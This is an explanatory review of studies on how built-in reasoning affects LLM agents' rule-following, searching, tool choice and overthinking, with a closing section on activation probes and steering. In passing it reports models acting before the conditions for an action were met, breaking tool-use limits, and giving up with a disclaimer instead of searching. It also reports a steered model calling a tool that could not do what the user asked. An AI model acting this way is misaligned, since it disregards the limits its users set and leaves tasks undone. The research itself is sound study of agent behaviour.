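Each model attempted every task three times with thinking on and three times with it off. The table gives the strict score, the percentage of attempts in which the model solved the task without breaking a rule.

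| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0 | 18.2 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 14.2 | 16.5 | +2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5 | 14.8 | −0.7 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 10.0 | 14.8 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 7.0 | 10.7 | +3.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.2 | 10.5 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.5 | 9.0 | +2.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.0 | 8.2 | +0.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.7 | 7.7 | −3.0 |

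Seven of the nine models did better with thinking, and the median change was a gain of 2.2 points. No model reached 20% in either mode. Over 600 attempts per score, Gemini 3 Pro gained two successes with thinking, o3 gained one and Claude lost four, all well within the variation between repeated runs. Kimi K2.5 lost 18, which is harder to explain by that variation.

A more lenient score also counts attempts in which the model broke a rule and then corrected the violation. The same seven models improved on this score, though the median change was only 1.0 point. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest lenient score in both modes, at about 34%, because it was best at correcting its own violations.

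### What "thinking off" meant

The models may have reasoned in writing even with thinking off. Ye and colleagues' published example prompt tells the model to write a "thought" section before it acts and a "reflection" section after it sees the results. Their template for writing the prompts keeps both sections in every task. The experiment may therefore show what built-in reasoning adds to a prompted thinking step, and the gain over no written reasoning could be larger.

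Thinking may never have been off for o3 and Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI and Google designed these models to reason before they answer, and Ye and colleagues do not explain how they prevented it. Telling a model not to think may not work. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of models that keep thinking when told not to, notes that such instructions are only effective to the extent that the model follows them. If these two models reasoned in both modes, that would explain why their scores hardly changed. Five of the other seven models improved, with a median change of 2.3 points.

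### Rules that meet new facts

Ye and colleagues divided their tasks by how the lookups depend on each other. A single-hop task needs one fact, such as the winner of an election. A multi-hop task needs a chain of lookups, each using the result of the one before. Parallel tasks contain several single lookups or several chains. The table shows strict scores averaged across all nine models.

| Task type | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change in points | Extra successes in 1,350 attempts |
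|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 13.0 | 13.3 | +0.3 | 4 |
| Parallel single-hop | 11.3 | 12.2 | +1.0 | 13 |
| Multi-hop | 13.9 | 17.0 | +3.1 | 42 |
| Parallel multi-hop | 5.3 | 6.4 | +1.1 | 15 |

More than half of the extra successes with thinking came from multi-hop tasks. In these, the model has to apply its rules to facts it doesn't have when it reads the question, much as an airline agent applies refund rules to a booking it has just looked up. The gain in parallel multi-hop tasks was smaller in points, but the models rarely solved these tasks with or without thinking. Thinking raised the score by about a fifth of its original value in both multi-hop types, and by less than a tenth in the other two types.

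However, each type has only 50 tasks, so if thinking turned one task from a certain failure into a certain success for every model, the average for that type would rise by 2 points. The 3.1-point gain equals about one and a half such tasks, and a different set of 50 could easily have given another result.

Ye and colleagues also put rules about the order of tool calls only in tasks with chains, because a single lookup has no order. Thinking may have helped models plan the order of their calls rather than apply rules to new facts. Separate violation rates for multi-hop tasks with and without ordering rules would help distinguish between these two explanations.

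### Different violations with thinking on

Every model broke at least one rule in more than half of its attempts, most often by making too many tool calls or by leaving required content out of the final answer. Thinking changed which rules some models broke. With thinking on, GPT-5.1 exceeded the limits on particular tools less often but the limit on total tool calls more often. Ye and colleagues suggest that thinking led it to plan its use of the restricted tools more carefully but also to explore more. They did not test this explanation, and they report the trade-off only for GPT-5.1.

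They attribute the lower scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 to overthinking, in which reasoning leads a model to abandon something that was right. In Claude's example, it had to use a search tool for parliamentary decisions to find what kind of vehicle the European Parliament voted to ban from sale. With or without thinking, Claude's first search found nothing because it left out the vehicle type. Without thinking, Claude then added only "combustion engine" and got the answer. With thinking, it added the vehicle type but also changed the subject from "vehicle sales" to "emissions". It later restored the subject, but by then it had changed the type of action from "ban" to "approval".

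Kimi K2.5 had to find where Palestinians and Israeli police had clashed on a certain date. Without thinking, it searched for "Israel" and then "Palestine", the two places the question suggested, and the tool returned the Al-Aqsa Mosque. With thinking, it reasoned that Jerusalem was a likely site, then tried the West Bank, and used up its tool calls without finding the event.

The mosque is in Jerusalem, so Kimi's reasoning was sound, and the search failed because the simulated tool listed the event under another name. A real search engine would probably have found it. Claude's changes would also have done less harm with a tool that accepted near matches. These examples may make overthinking look more harmful than it is for an agent that works with ordinary tools. Ye and colleagues don't report how often overthinking happened, and the drop in Claude's strict score was so small that it may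 need no explanation.

A third example is closer to rule-breaking. The checking program returned an error to Seed-2.0-Pro because a tool for finding academic papers could be called only together with a second tool. Without thinking, the model then called both. With thinking, it reasoned that it had already used the second tool, called the first one alone and got the same error. Yet Seed-2.0-Pro gained more from thinking than any other model, so such failures can't have been typical of it.

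### Rules given during a conversation

Users often mention their requirements in passing, long before they matter. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent and Peking University, tested how models handle this in 209 Chinese dialogues of 12 to 76 turns, many of them filled with irrelevant chat. The models had no tools and only wrote replies.

Five of the models ran with thinking both on and off: Hy3 and its preview version, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and Qwen 3.6 Plus. The score is the percentage of requirements that a reply meets, weighted by importance. In three of the six kinds of task, a reply that gets the central point wrong scores zero. The table shows the average scores of the five models.

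| What the task requires | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking out the objects that meet a compound condition | 58.2 | 78.7 | 20.5 |
| Recalling a detail that the user mentioned once | 31.0 | 49.1 | 18.1 |
| Carrying out many detailed and revised instructions | 64.4 | 77.5 | 13.1 |
| Working out what a word such as "it" refers to | 38.9 | 46.2 | 7.3 |
| Using the latest version of values that kept changing | 60.4 | 63.5 | 3.2 |
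| Holding back when the conditions for acting are not met | 54.3 | 55.2 | 0.9 |

Thinking raised all five models' scores by at least 13 points on tasks that test memory. In one of these tasks, the user complains about cat hair on the sofa and, 43 turns later, asks for a list of flowers for the home and suggests lilies, which are poisonous to cats. The model has to recall the cat and check every flower on its list, because tulips and hyacinths are poisonous too.

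Thinking made almost no difference when the right response was to hold back, with changes ranging from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 2.6. In one task, the user lists the formal conditions for quarantining a batch of medicine, such as an order signed by the head of quality control. Over the following turns, the user mentions only weak signals, such as an unsigned draft and a screenshot. The user then says that the quality director wants a list of quarantine actions for each batch. The correct reply records the situation and the missing conditions but gives no actions.

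Ye, Tao and colleagues conclude that models tend to act too early and that longer reasoning does not fix this. They recommend training that rewards useful restraint. The test may also not be sensitive enough to detect a benefit. Scores for holding back ranged only from 49.8% to 64.8% across all 22 configurations. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which came last overall, scored 56.2%, higher than several far stronger models with thinking on.

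Thinking also did little on average for tasks in which values kept changing, but its effect varied widely between models. In one task, a monthly price goes from 99 to 79, then to 129 and back to 99, and the annual price depends on it. Thinking raised Qwen 3.6 Plus's score on such tasks by 10.3 points and lowered Kimi K2.5's by 9.4. Models drifted less when the history contained only the user's messages, without the models' own earlier replies. An old reply with an outdated price could mislead a model in the same way as the outdated notes in the file-lock study.

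There is reason to be cautious about the large gains. In most kinds of task, including the memory tasks, the history contained the model's own earlier replies, so thinking could have helped partly by improving those replies. The gains are also smaller on a stricter measure, the share of replies that met every requirement, which rose from 16.4% to 20.9% on average. Two of the five models are Tencent's own, although the other three gained about as much.

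### Rules about the form of an answer

Some rules, such as a ban on commas or a minimum of 400 words, require no new facts or long memory. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Thinking Fails* that reasoning often made models worse at obeying such rules. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, and ComplexBench, whose 1,150 instructions are more complicated. When they prompted models to reason step by step before answering, accuracy fell for 13 of 14 models on IFEval and for all 14 on ComplexBench. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, dropped from 75.2% to 59.0% on IFEval.

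Stronger models' scores dropped much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2% on IFEval with either prompted reasoning or extended thinking. On ComplexBench, its score fell from 69.8% to 67.0% with prompted reasoning and to 69.0% with extended thinking.

Li, Yu and colleagues read the cases where reasoning changed the outcome. When models reasoned, they often focused on the content and missed a simple rule, or added something helpful that broke one, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be in another language. Reasoning could also help, such as when the model had to use the letter q six times.

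To explain the losses, the team measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. For each prompt, they calculated β, the average weight on the tokens that state the rules while the model writes its answer, and compared

Δβ = β(no reasoning) − β(reasoning)

In most cases Δβ was positive, meaning the rules received less weight after reasoning. On average, the drop was larger when reasoning made the answer worse than when reasoning improved it.

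This is weaker evidence than it looks. Attention weights add up to 1 across the whole context, so long reasoning takes weight away from everything else even when it does no harm. Attention dropped more in failed answers, which is more informative, but that result comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The team also did not change the attention directly to see whether the answers improved.

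Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, also used IFEval to test models whose built-in reasoning can be switched on and off. In five sizes of Qwen3, thinking lowered the share of prompts on which the model obeyed every rule by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. In four of Tencent's Hunyuan models, thinking raised that share by 0 to 3.3 points. All nine changes are smaller than two standard errors in a paired comparison, so the overall effect could be slightly harmful, slightly helpful or zero.

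The average changes are small because larger changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. Thinking changed the result from pass to fail, or from fail to pass, on 10% to 20% of prompts for Qwen3 and 19% to 24% for Hunyuan. Senthil Kumar grouped the rules to see where these changes came from. Five kinds of rule, which he calls planning rules, concern the answer as a whole and require counting or coordinating its parts. Nine kinds, which he calls precision rules, depend on exact wording or punctuation, so one stray comma is a failure. With thinking, Qwen3 followed planning rules 5.3 points more often and precision rules 8.5 points less often.

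Senthil Kumar grouped the rules after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split in those models partly reflects how he chose the groups. He then applied the same groups to the Hunyuan models, which is a fairer test. All four Hunyuan models improved on planning rules, by 10.6 to 20.1 points, and got worse on precision rules, by 5.3 to 9.6 points.

Much of the loss on precision rules may come from longer answers, which contain more places to make a mistake. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of Qwen3 answers of similar length, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. This comparison leaves out the cases in which thinking changed the length most, so it doesn't show exactly how much of the loss is due to length.

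### Which rules benefit

These results don't fit a simple division between rules that an agent must combine with new facts and rules that it only has to remember. CCTU gives some evidence that thinking helps when new facts are involved, but the large memory gain in Hy-MultiTurn came without any lookups. The memory tasks also required more than remembering, since the model had to work out what owning a cat meant for a list of flowers.

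It seems to matter more whether the model can finish applying the rule before it acts. An agent can decide in its reasoning which plants meet a condition or what refund a customer is allowed, and then it only has to carry out the decision. But an agent told to avoid commas has to follow that rule at every word of the answer, after the reasoning has ended.

Even for rules that allow planning, mentioning the rule in the reasoning is not enough to make an agent follow it. Senthil Kumar used a small search model to score how relevant each reasoning trace was to the rule. For planning rules, relevance had almost no correlation with success (about 0.02). Average relevance was highest when Qwen3 obeyed the rule without thinking but broke it with thinking. The search model measures only whether a trace is on topic, so some of these traces may have discussed the rule and drawn the wrong conclusion.

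For rules about form, checking a finished draft may work better than thinking beforehand. Li, Yu and colleagues had models review their reasoning and answer, then revise them if necessary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's IFEval score rose to 92.1%, above the 90.6% it got without reasoning, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 74.3%, compared with 63.6%. But the weakest models made their answers worse, and on ComplexBench 10 of the 14 models scored lower with the review than with reasoning alone. An agent could review a message in the same way before sending it.

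The benefit of thinking is most doubtful for rules that forbid an action. Thinking hardly helped with these rules in Hy-MultiTurn, although it ought to, since an agent can check whether the conditions for an action are met before taking it. Those models received no instruction to make this check, whereas Anthropic's airline prompt told Claude to verify every planned action against the policy. A specific instruction to check may do more than longer reasoning to stop an agent from taking forbidden actions.

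## When does thinking help or hurt in multi-step work?

Thinking can help an agent work out what follows from the facts it already has, but the agent still has to look up any facts it lacks. Most multi-step tasks require both reasoning and lookups. In CCTU, thinking helped most with questions that required a chain of lookups. But an agent can also reason about what a lookup would probably return and then skip the lookup.

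### Chains of dependent searches

*Learning to Program Retrievals* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Qwen3 models on seven sets of factual questions, with built-in thinking on and off. Three sets contain single-hop questions, and the other four contain multi-hop questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born.

The models used several search methods. In standard retrieval, the program searches once and gives the results to the model. IRCoT and Search-o1 prompt the model to alternate between reasoning and searching. Search-R1 trains the model to do this with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that led to correct answers more likely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the question sets of each kind.

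| Model and method | Single-hop, thinking off | Single-hop, thinking on | Multi-hop, thinking off | Multi-hop, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one search | 36.4 | 43.2 | 14.8 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, IRCoT | 40.1 | 42.1 | 20.5 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Search-o1 | 42.4 | 39.5 | 19.6 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Search-R1 | 54.8 | 54.0 | 41.0 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 | 56.5 | 55.7 | 44.1 | 41.9 |

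With methods that used only prompting to make Qwen3-4B keep searching, thinking added 6 to 7 points on multi-hop questions. On single-hop questions, it added 2 points with IRCoT but lowered the score by almost 3 with Search-o1. With only one search, thinking helped little on multi-hop questions, perhaps because the model couldn't search again after working out what to look up next.

Much of the multi-hop gain comes from Bamboogle, a set of only 125 questions, on which IRCoT went from 33 correct answers to 57. Without Bamboogle, the gains shrink to about 3 points for both prompted methods. Still, both methods improved on all four multi-hop sets, so the direction of the effect is fairly reliable for this model.

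The larger Qwen3-8B appeared to gain far more from thinking. Its average over all seven sets rose from about 9% to 32% with both IRCoT and Search-o1. But with thinking off, the model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Kim and colleagues flag these scores as a breakdown, so the gain doesn't show how much thinking helps a model that is working properly.

Models trained with Search-R1 scored 1 or 2 points lower with thinking, a difference that could easily come from chance in training. But Kim and colleagues also found that models trained with thinking on searched less often per question and used many more tokens on reasoning. When the researchers doubled the maximum length of the reasoning, the model used the extra length. If a model skips a search when answering a question about a director's birthplace, it can end up guessing a fact that the rest of its reasoning depends on.

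Search-R1 already includes written reasoning between searches, so this comparison probably shows the effect of adding built-in reasoning to those shorter thoughts. It doesn't show that a search agent would do best with no reasoning.

### Facts to derive and facts to fetch

Thinking should help more on a multi-step problem that contains all the information the agent needs than on an equally long chain of searches. A competition maths problem, for example, can take many steps, each depending on the one before, without requiring any lookups.

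Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, tested both kinds of task with the same system. One copy of Qwen3-8B, the orchestrator, planned the work and delegated parts of it to three other copies, the sub-agents, which could search the web, run Python code or read files. The researchers switched thinking on for the orchestrator alone, the sub-agents alone, or all four. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

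| Test | Tasks | No thinking | Orchestrator thinks | Sub-agents think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 60 | 20.0 | 55.0 | 25.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 42.4 | 58.6 | 41.9 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 165 | 12.7 | 23.0 | 15.8 |
| MuSiQue (multi-hop search questions) | 200 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| HLE (very hard academic questions) | 200 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

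The orchestrator's thinking added 35 points in maths and 16 in science, but only 3 on the multi-hop search questions. That 3-point gain is six questions, less than one standard error in an unpaired comparison. The maths gain is about four standard errors, even with only 60 problems. HLE doesn't fit this pattern, but the system solved so few of its questions that thinking had little chance to help.

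The orchestrator's tool calls fit the same explanation. With thinking on, it stopped using tools for maths, and its calls on the science questions fell from 72 to 5. On the multi-hop search questions, every configuration made roughly 260 to 330 calls, because the system couldn't get the facts any other way.

Thinking by the sub-agents helped much less. They carried out narrow jobs defined by the orchestrator, which left them little to plan. The orchestrator's thinking also made up for weak sub-agents. Without any thinking, the system scored 7.9% on GAIA with very small sub-agents and 13.3% with large ones. When the orchestrator thought before acting, the scores rose to 23.0% and 23.6%.

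These results come from a single family of models, and the maths score partly reflects a benefit of thinking that doesn't depend on tool use. Without tools, thinking doubled Qwen3-8B's AIME score from 18.3% to 36.7%.

### Reasoning that replaces a lookup

Żywot and colleagues also looked for tasks that the orchestrator solved without thinking but failed with it. They describe three ways this happened and give one example of each:

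- **Skipping a tool.** The orchestrator tried to do a computation in its reasoning and reached a confident wrong answer. Without thinking, it had sent the problem to the code tool and got it right.
- **Corrupting a query.** The orchestrator already had a strong belief about part of the question, and it wrote a search that could only confirm that belief. Without thinking, it ran a neutral search and found the answer in one call.
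- **Giving up before trying.** The orchestrator reasoned that an old version of an online document would be inaccessible. It returned a disclaimer instead of the one-word answer, without running a search.

In all three cases, the orchestrator used reasoning to answer a question that a tool call would have answered better. But thinking before a call can also prevent wasted turns. One GAIA task asks for a line of dialogue from an online video. Without thinking, the orchestrator called a video-analysis tool that did not exist, got nothing back, and kept trying until it had used all 15 turns. With thinking, it identified in its reasoning that it had no such tool and found the line with one web search.

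For both the missing tool and the old document, the orchestrator had to judge what was available. It could work out which tools it had from its own instructions, but it could only learn whether the document was online by trying to open it. A developer could therefore reasonably tell an agent to reason about its plan but test any assumption that a quick tool call can check. Żywot and colleagues did not test such an instruction.

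### Measuring overthinking

Individual cases don't show how often reasoning replaces useful action, or how much harm it does. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, tried to measure both in agents that fix software bugs. They defined overthinking as relying too heavily on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. So an agent can think at length about a bug without overthinking, as long as it then runs a test that could prove it wrong.

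The agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, where Anthropic had also tested its think tool. The researchers found three patterns in the logs. An agent with "analysis paralysis" writes increasingly elaborate plans but carries out little of them. An agent that takes "rogue actions" issues several dependent actions at once, without waiting to see whether the first worked. In "premature disengagement", the agent stops because it has predicted the outcome instead of checking it.

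Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each complete log and scored it from 0 to 10. Scores up to 3 meant that the agent interacted appropriately with its environment, and scores of 8 or more meant that it had lost touch with its environment. The scoring instructions described the three patterns but avoided the word "overthinking", in case the model had its own idea of what the word meant. The researchers did not tell the model whether the fix had worked. Four experts scored 20 of the logs by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with the model's.

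The results cover 3,908 logs from 19 models. Models with higher overthinking scores fixed fewer bugs. Each additional point on the overthinking score went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among models trained to reason and about 16 percentage points lower among other models. The reasoning models averaged 3.5, about 1.6 times the others' average of 2.2, though Cuadron and colleagues describe it as nearly three times as high.

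The team also ran OpenAI's o1 at low reasoning effort several times on each bug and kept the attempt with the lowest overthinking score. A single attempt succeeded 21.0% of the time. Choosing the lowest-scoring attempt raised the success rate to 27.3% with two attempts and 30.3% with three. Choosing at random would have left it at about 21%, so the score helps predict which attempts succeed.

### Does overthinking cause the failures?

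The link between overthinking scores and failures is a correlation, and several things, including model ability, could produce it without overthinking causing any harm. Among both reasoning and non-reasoning models, smaller ones had higher overthinking scores, and small models fail to fix bugs for many other reasons. When Cuadron and colleagues compared two models of the same size, the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models disappeared. The reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged 2.28, and the non-reasoning model Qwen2.5-32B averaged 2.31.

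Failure can also come before the overthinking. The judge's instructions describe rogue actions as actions an agent takes after setbacks. An agent that has tried three fixes without success is more likely to start guessing or give up, and the judge will then give it a high overthinking score. Premature disengagement is even harder to separate from failure, because an agent that stops before finishing has usually failed.

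OpenAI hides o1's reasoning, so the judge scored only what the model did. A high score for o1 therefore means that it acted like a model that reasons too much, which is weaker evidence about its reasoning than the name of the score suggests.

Changing the action format had a larger effect than any selection by score. At high effort, o1 fixed 29.1% of the bugs when it wrote its actions as text and 47.7% when it used OpenAI's native tool-call format. Its average overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. The better format may have reduced overthinking and so led to more fixes, or it may have helped o1 act correctly, which left fewer setbacks for the judge to penalise.

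Choosing between attempts provides better evidence because it compares the same model on the same bug, which rules out differences in model ability and task difficulty. But the judge reads the whole log, so its overthinking score may also reflect other signs that an attempt is going badly, such as an error the agent never fixed. The researchers could have checked this by asking the same judge to pick the attempt more likely to work. If that had improved results as much, the overthinking score would have added nothing. A direct test of whether overthinking causes failure would interrupt some agents when they start to overthink, make them run a check, and compare their results with those of agents left alone.

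The models are also old. Cuadron and colleagues tested o1, DeepSeek-R1 and others from 2024 and early 2025, before the release of Claude 4 and M2. Even in its best format, o1 fixed a far smaller share of the bugs than MiniMax later reported for M2. Whether newer models overthink less, or in other ways, can't be determined from the 2025 figures. The failures in Żywot and colleagues' newer system suggest that overthinking still occurs, at least in small models.

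### Choosing tools from a large collection

An agent with thousands of tools has to search for tools as well as facts. *ToolSearcher* tests this on 765 requests and a collection of about 16,000 tools. In each search, the agent writes a query and gets descriptions of five tools. It can search several times before submitting a list of the tools needed for the request.

One comparison used two small models trained for this task. Each was trained and tested in two versions, one that wrote a reasoning step before every search and one that did not. A second comparison switched built-in thinking on and off in three larger models without special training. The table gives F1 and exact-match scores. F1 combines the share of needed tools that the agent chose with the share of chosen tools that were needed, on a scale of 0 to 100. An exact match means the agent's list of tools was entirely correct.

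| Model | F1, without reasoning step or thinking | F1, with it | Exact match, without it | Exact match, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to search | 51.3 | 46.2 | 27.8% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to search | 53.1 | 49.6 | 31.6% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.3 | 39.2 | 18.2% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.3 | 38.8 | 17.8% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.1 | 26.8 | 24.7% | 12.6% |

F1 fell in all five models. The results have no error margins, but these can be estimated for exact matches because each answer either matches or doesn't. Only the drops in exact matches for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.6-27B exceed two standard errors in an unpaired comparison. Qwen3.6-27B lost almost half of its exact matches, a drop large enough that poor tool choice may not be the only cause. Some answers may have been in the wrong format, for example.

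*ToolSearcher* suggests that untrained reasoning can widen a search beyond the function the user needs. Żywot and colleagues saw a similar problem when their orchestrator's beliefs changed its query. In both cases, the user's own words would have been a better query than the model's version.

The task may also have required little planning. Most of the training requests combine tools that work in parallel, so the choice of one tool rarely depends on another. On requests that needed tools from different categories, the reasoning step raised the F1 of both trained models, from 29.4 to 30.2 and from 28.4 to 32.7. This would fit the idea that reasoning helps when the parts of a task depend on each other, but both gains are small, and two of the three untrained models did worse with reasoning on the same requests.

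### What training rewards

For search, training mattered much more than thinking. Qwen3-4B averaged 33.9% across Kim and colleagues' seven question sets with thinking on and the best prompted method, compared with 46.9% with thinking off after Search-R1 training.

Training can also determine how an agent divides its effort between thinking and searching. Standard Search-R1 training rewards correct final answers but not the searches themselves, so a model that can often answer after a long thought may gradually stop searching. *ToolSearcher* instead rewards each search that finds a needed tool for the first time. With only the reward for the final result, its agent's average number of search rounds fell from 4 to 2 in training, and its F1 fell from 51.3 to 39.4.

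*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents which deliberated and made fewer tool calls did better than agents that called tools often or relied mainly on their own long reasoning. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' results, where fewer searches went with slightly lower scores. But Yu and colleagues used tests of maths, science and programming, where a tool mostly checks or speeds up a step that the model could work out itself. A search agent that skips a search may lack a fact it needs.

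A developer can shift this balance directly through the reward formula. In one formula that Yu and colleagues describe, a correct answer earns 1 point plus 0.1 for every tool call. The bonus is capped because the model could otherwise learn to make pointless calls. Another formula penalizes outputs beyond a safe length, subtracting steadily more until the penalty reaches −1 at the maximum length. These rewards give a model a reason to act more or write less, whatever the task needs.

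The examples used in training matter too. Before reinforcement learning, Yu and colleagues taught two models to use tools by having them imitate recorded runs. One set of runs was synthetic, made by replacing some of the steps in long written solutions with tool calls and their results. The other set contained complete real runs, in which the agent worked out which part of the problem needed a tool, checked the results and recovered from mistakes.

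Qwen3-4B scored 3.7% on the 2025 AIME problems after training on the synthetic runs and 29.8% after training on the real ones, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. Qwen2.5-7B scored 5.2% and 18.2%, respectively. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to the reasoning around the tool calls, from which a model can learn when and why to use a tool. This is plausible, but the two training sets came from different sources and probably differed in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the reasoning alone.

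### How much thinking, and at what cost

More thinking doesn't necessarily mean more overthinking, at least by Cuadron and colleagues' measure. o1 fixed 29.1% of the bugs at high reasoning effort and 21.0% at low effort, and its average overthinking score was slightly lower at high effort (2.43 against 2.77). The extra reasoning apparently helped it plan better and lose touch with its environment less often. However, the overthinking scores varied widely from log to log.

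On the airline tasks in Princeton's leaderboard, by contrast, two models did no better at a higher reasoning setting, but with only 50 tasks, that test can't rule out a gain of 8 points. Bug fixing may also offer more to reason about, since an agent has to find the cause of a fault as well as fix it. In Kim and colleagues' search task, where the agent was missing facts, raising the limit on reasoning length didn't help.

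Cuadron and colleagues paid $400 for the low-effort run and $1,400 for the high-effort one. If both runs covered all 500 bugs in the benchmark, the low-effort run fixed 105 of them for just under $4 each, and the extra $1,000 for high effort fixed about 40 more at roughly $25 each.

Several cheap attempts can be a better use of money than one expensive attempt. Two low-effort attempts per bug cost $800 in total and achieved 27.3% when the judge chose between them. Three cost $1,200 and achieved 30.3%. That is 1.2 points above high effort, but the difference is less than half a standard error, even with 500 bugs, so the two approaches performed about equally. The saving is also smaller than it looks, because the $1,200 is exactly three times the price of one run and so excludes the judge, which had to read every log in full.

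Thinking can also make up for some of the time it takes by reducing the number of turns and tool calls. Without thinking, Żywot and colleagues' system of four Qwen3-8B copies averaged 7.9 seconds, 3.6 turns and 2.7 tool calls per question. When the orchestrator thought before acting, the system averaged 2.0 turns and 1.1 calls, and the average time rose by only 0.6 seconds. The time fell from 11.6 seconds to 8.6 on multi-hop search questions, but rose from 4.7 to 8.6 on maths, where the system already made few calls without thinking.

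When only the sub-agents thought, the average rose to 14.0 seconds. The orchestrator made about as many calls as before, but each took longer because a sub-agent wrote out its reasoning first. When the orchestrator and sub-agents both thought, the average was lower, at 10.6 seconds, probably because the orchestrator gave the sub-agents less to do when it thought first.

The effect of thinking on token use depended on how the program handled the history. Żywot and colleagues also ran a single Qwen3-8B agent that used the tools itself and reread the whole conversation at every turn. Thinking nearly doubled its token use, from 10,100 to 19,500 per question, but raised its average time only from 21.8 seconds to 24.8. The four-copy system gave the orchestrator a short summary of earlier steps instead of the full history, and used between 9,100 and 11,700 tokens wherever the thinking took place.

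## Is the action chosen before the reasoning is written?

Reasoning is worth generating only if it can still change what the agent does. In the file-lock study, swapping one written thought for another changed the next command, so the text did control the action. But that test doesn't show whether the model chose its original command before writing the reasoning. A model could settle on a command first and then write reasoning that leads to it, and swapping the thought would still change the command.

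To find out when an action is chosen, researchers look at the model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer passes to the next as the model processes a token.

### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one piece of information from the activations. To build one for tool calls, researchers run the model on many requests and save the activations from one layer at one moment, such as just before the first word of reasoning. They label each request by whether the model ended up calling a tool. Then they look for weights w such that

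p = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

is close to 1 for requests that ended in a call and close to 0 for the others. Here x is the saved list of numbers, w · x is their weighted sum, and σ turns that sum into a probability. The researchers then test the probe on requests they left out of the fitting.

Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher probability to a randomly picked request that ended in a call than to a randomly picked one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. If 87% of cases end the same way, a probe that always predicts that outcome is 87% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5.

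A high score means that the activations contain information that correlates with the later choice, but the model may not use that information, and it may not represent a choice. A low score doesn't prove that the information is absent, since it may be in another layer or in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

Steering changes the activations and measures what happens to the behaviour. A common recipe subtracts the average activation in the no-call cases from the average in the call cases, which gives a direction v. While the model runs, the researchers replace an activation h with

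h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes away from calling. If the model then calls tools more often, and an equally strong push in an unrelated direction has no effect, the direction influences the choice. But a strong push can put the model into a state that it never reaches by itself, so steering doesn't prove that the model normally decides this way. It also gives information about timing only if the researchers push at one moment and then leave the model alone.

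### Reading the choice before the first word

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used both methods to study how two small open models that reason before they act, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, choose whether to call a tool. The first benchmark, When2Call, gives the model a request and a list of tools, which may be empty. In about 57% of cases, the right response is a tool call. In the others, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the tools can't do the job. The team built the second benchmark from two parts of BFCL, one with requests that an available tool can handle and one with requests that none of the tools fit.

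Before the first reasoning token, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the AUROC dropped, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's early prediction matched its final one in over 80% of cases, and the final prediction almost always matched what the model did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B also gave a strong early signal, but the probe's early and final predictions matched less often.

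The dip could occur even if the models' choice stayed the same. A probe reads the activations at one token at a time, and the activations at an early reasoning word also have to produce the next word. The information remains at the prompt, where the model can still access it.

### Pushing the model towards a call

For the steering test, Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated v from activations just before the reasoning. They tried to suppress calls in 100 held-out cases where the model had made one, and to induce calls in 100 where it had not. The table shows how often the choice flipped at the strongest setting. That setting was α = 12, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where the activations are much larger and it was α = 30.

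| Model and benchmark | Thinking | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | On | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | On | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | On | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | On | 58% | 79% |

A vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, with activations of similar size, flipped no choices, so the tool-call direction influences the choice.

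In one case, the user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", but the only tool set the playback volume. Without steering, the model reasoned that it had no way to play a song, and said so. When steered towards calling the tool, it again noted that the tool only adjusted the volume, but then suggested that the user might be asking for the song and that this was the function for it. It concluded that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100" and called the tool with that value.

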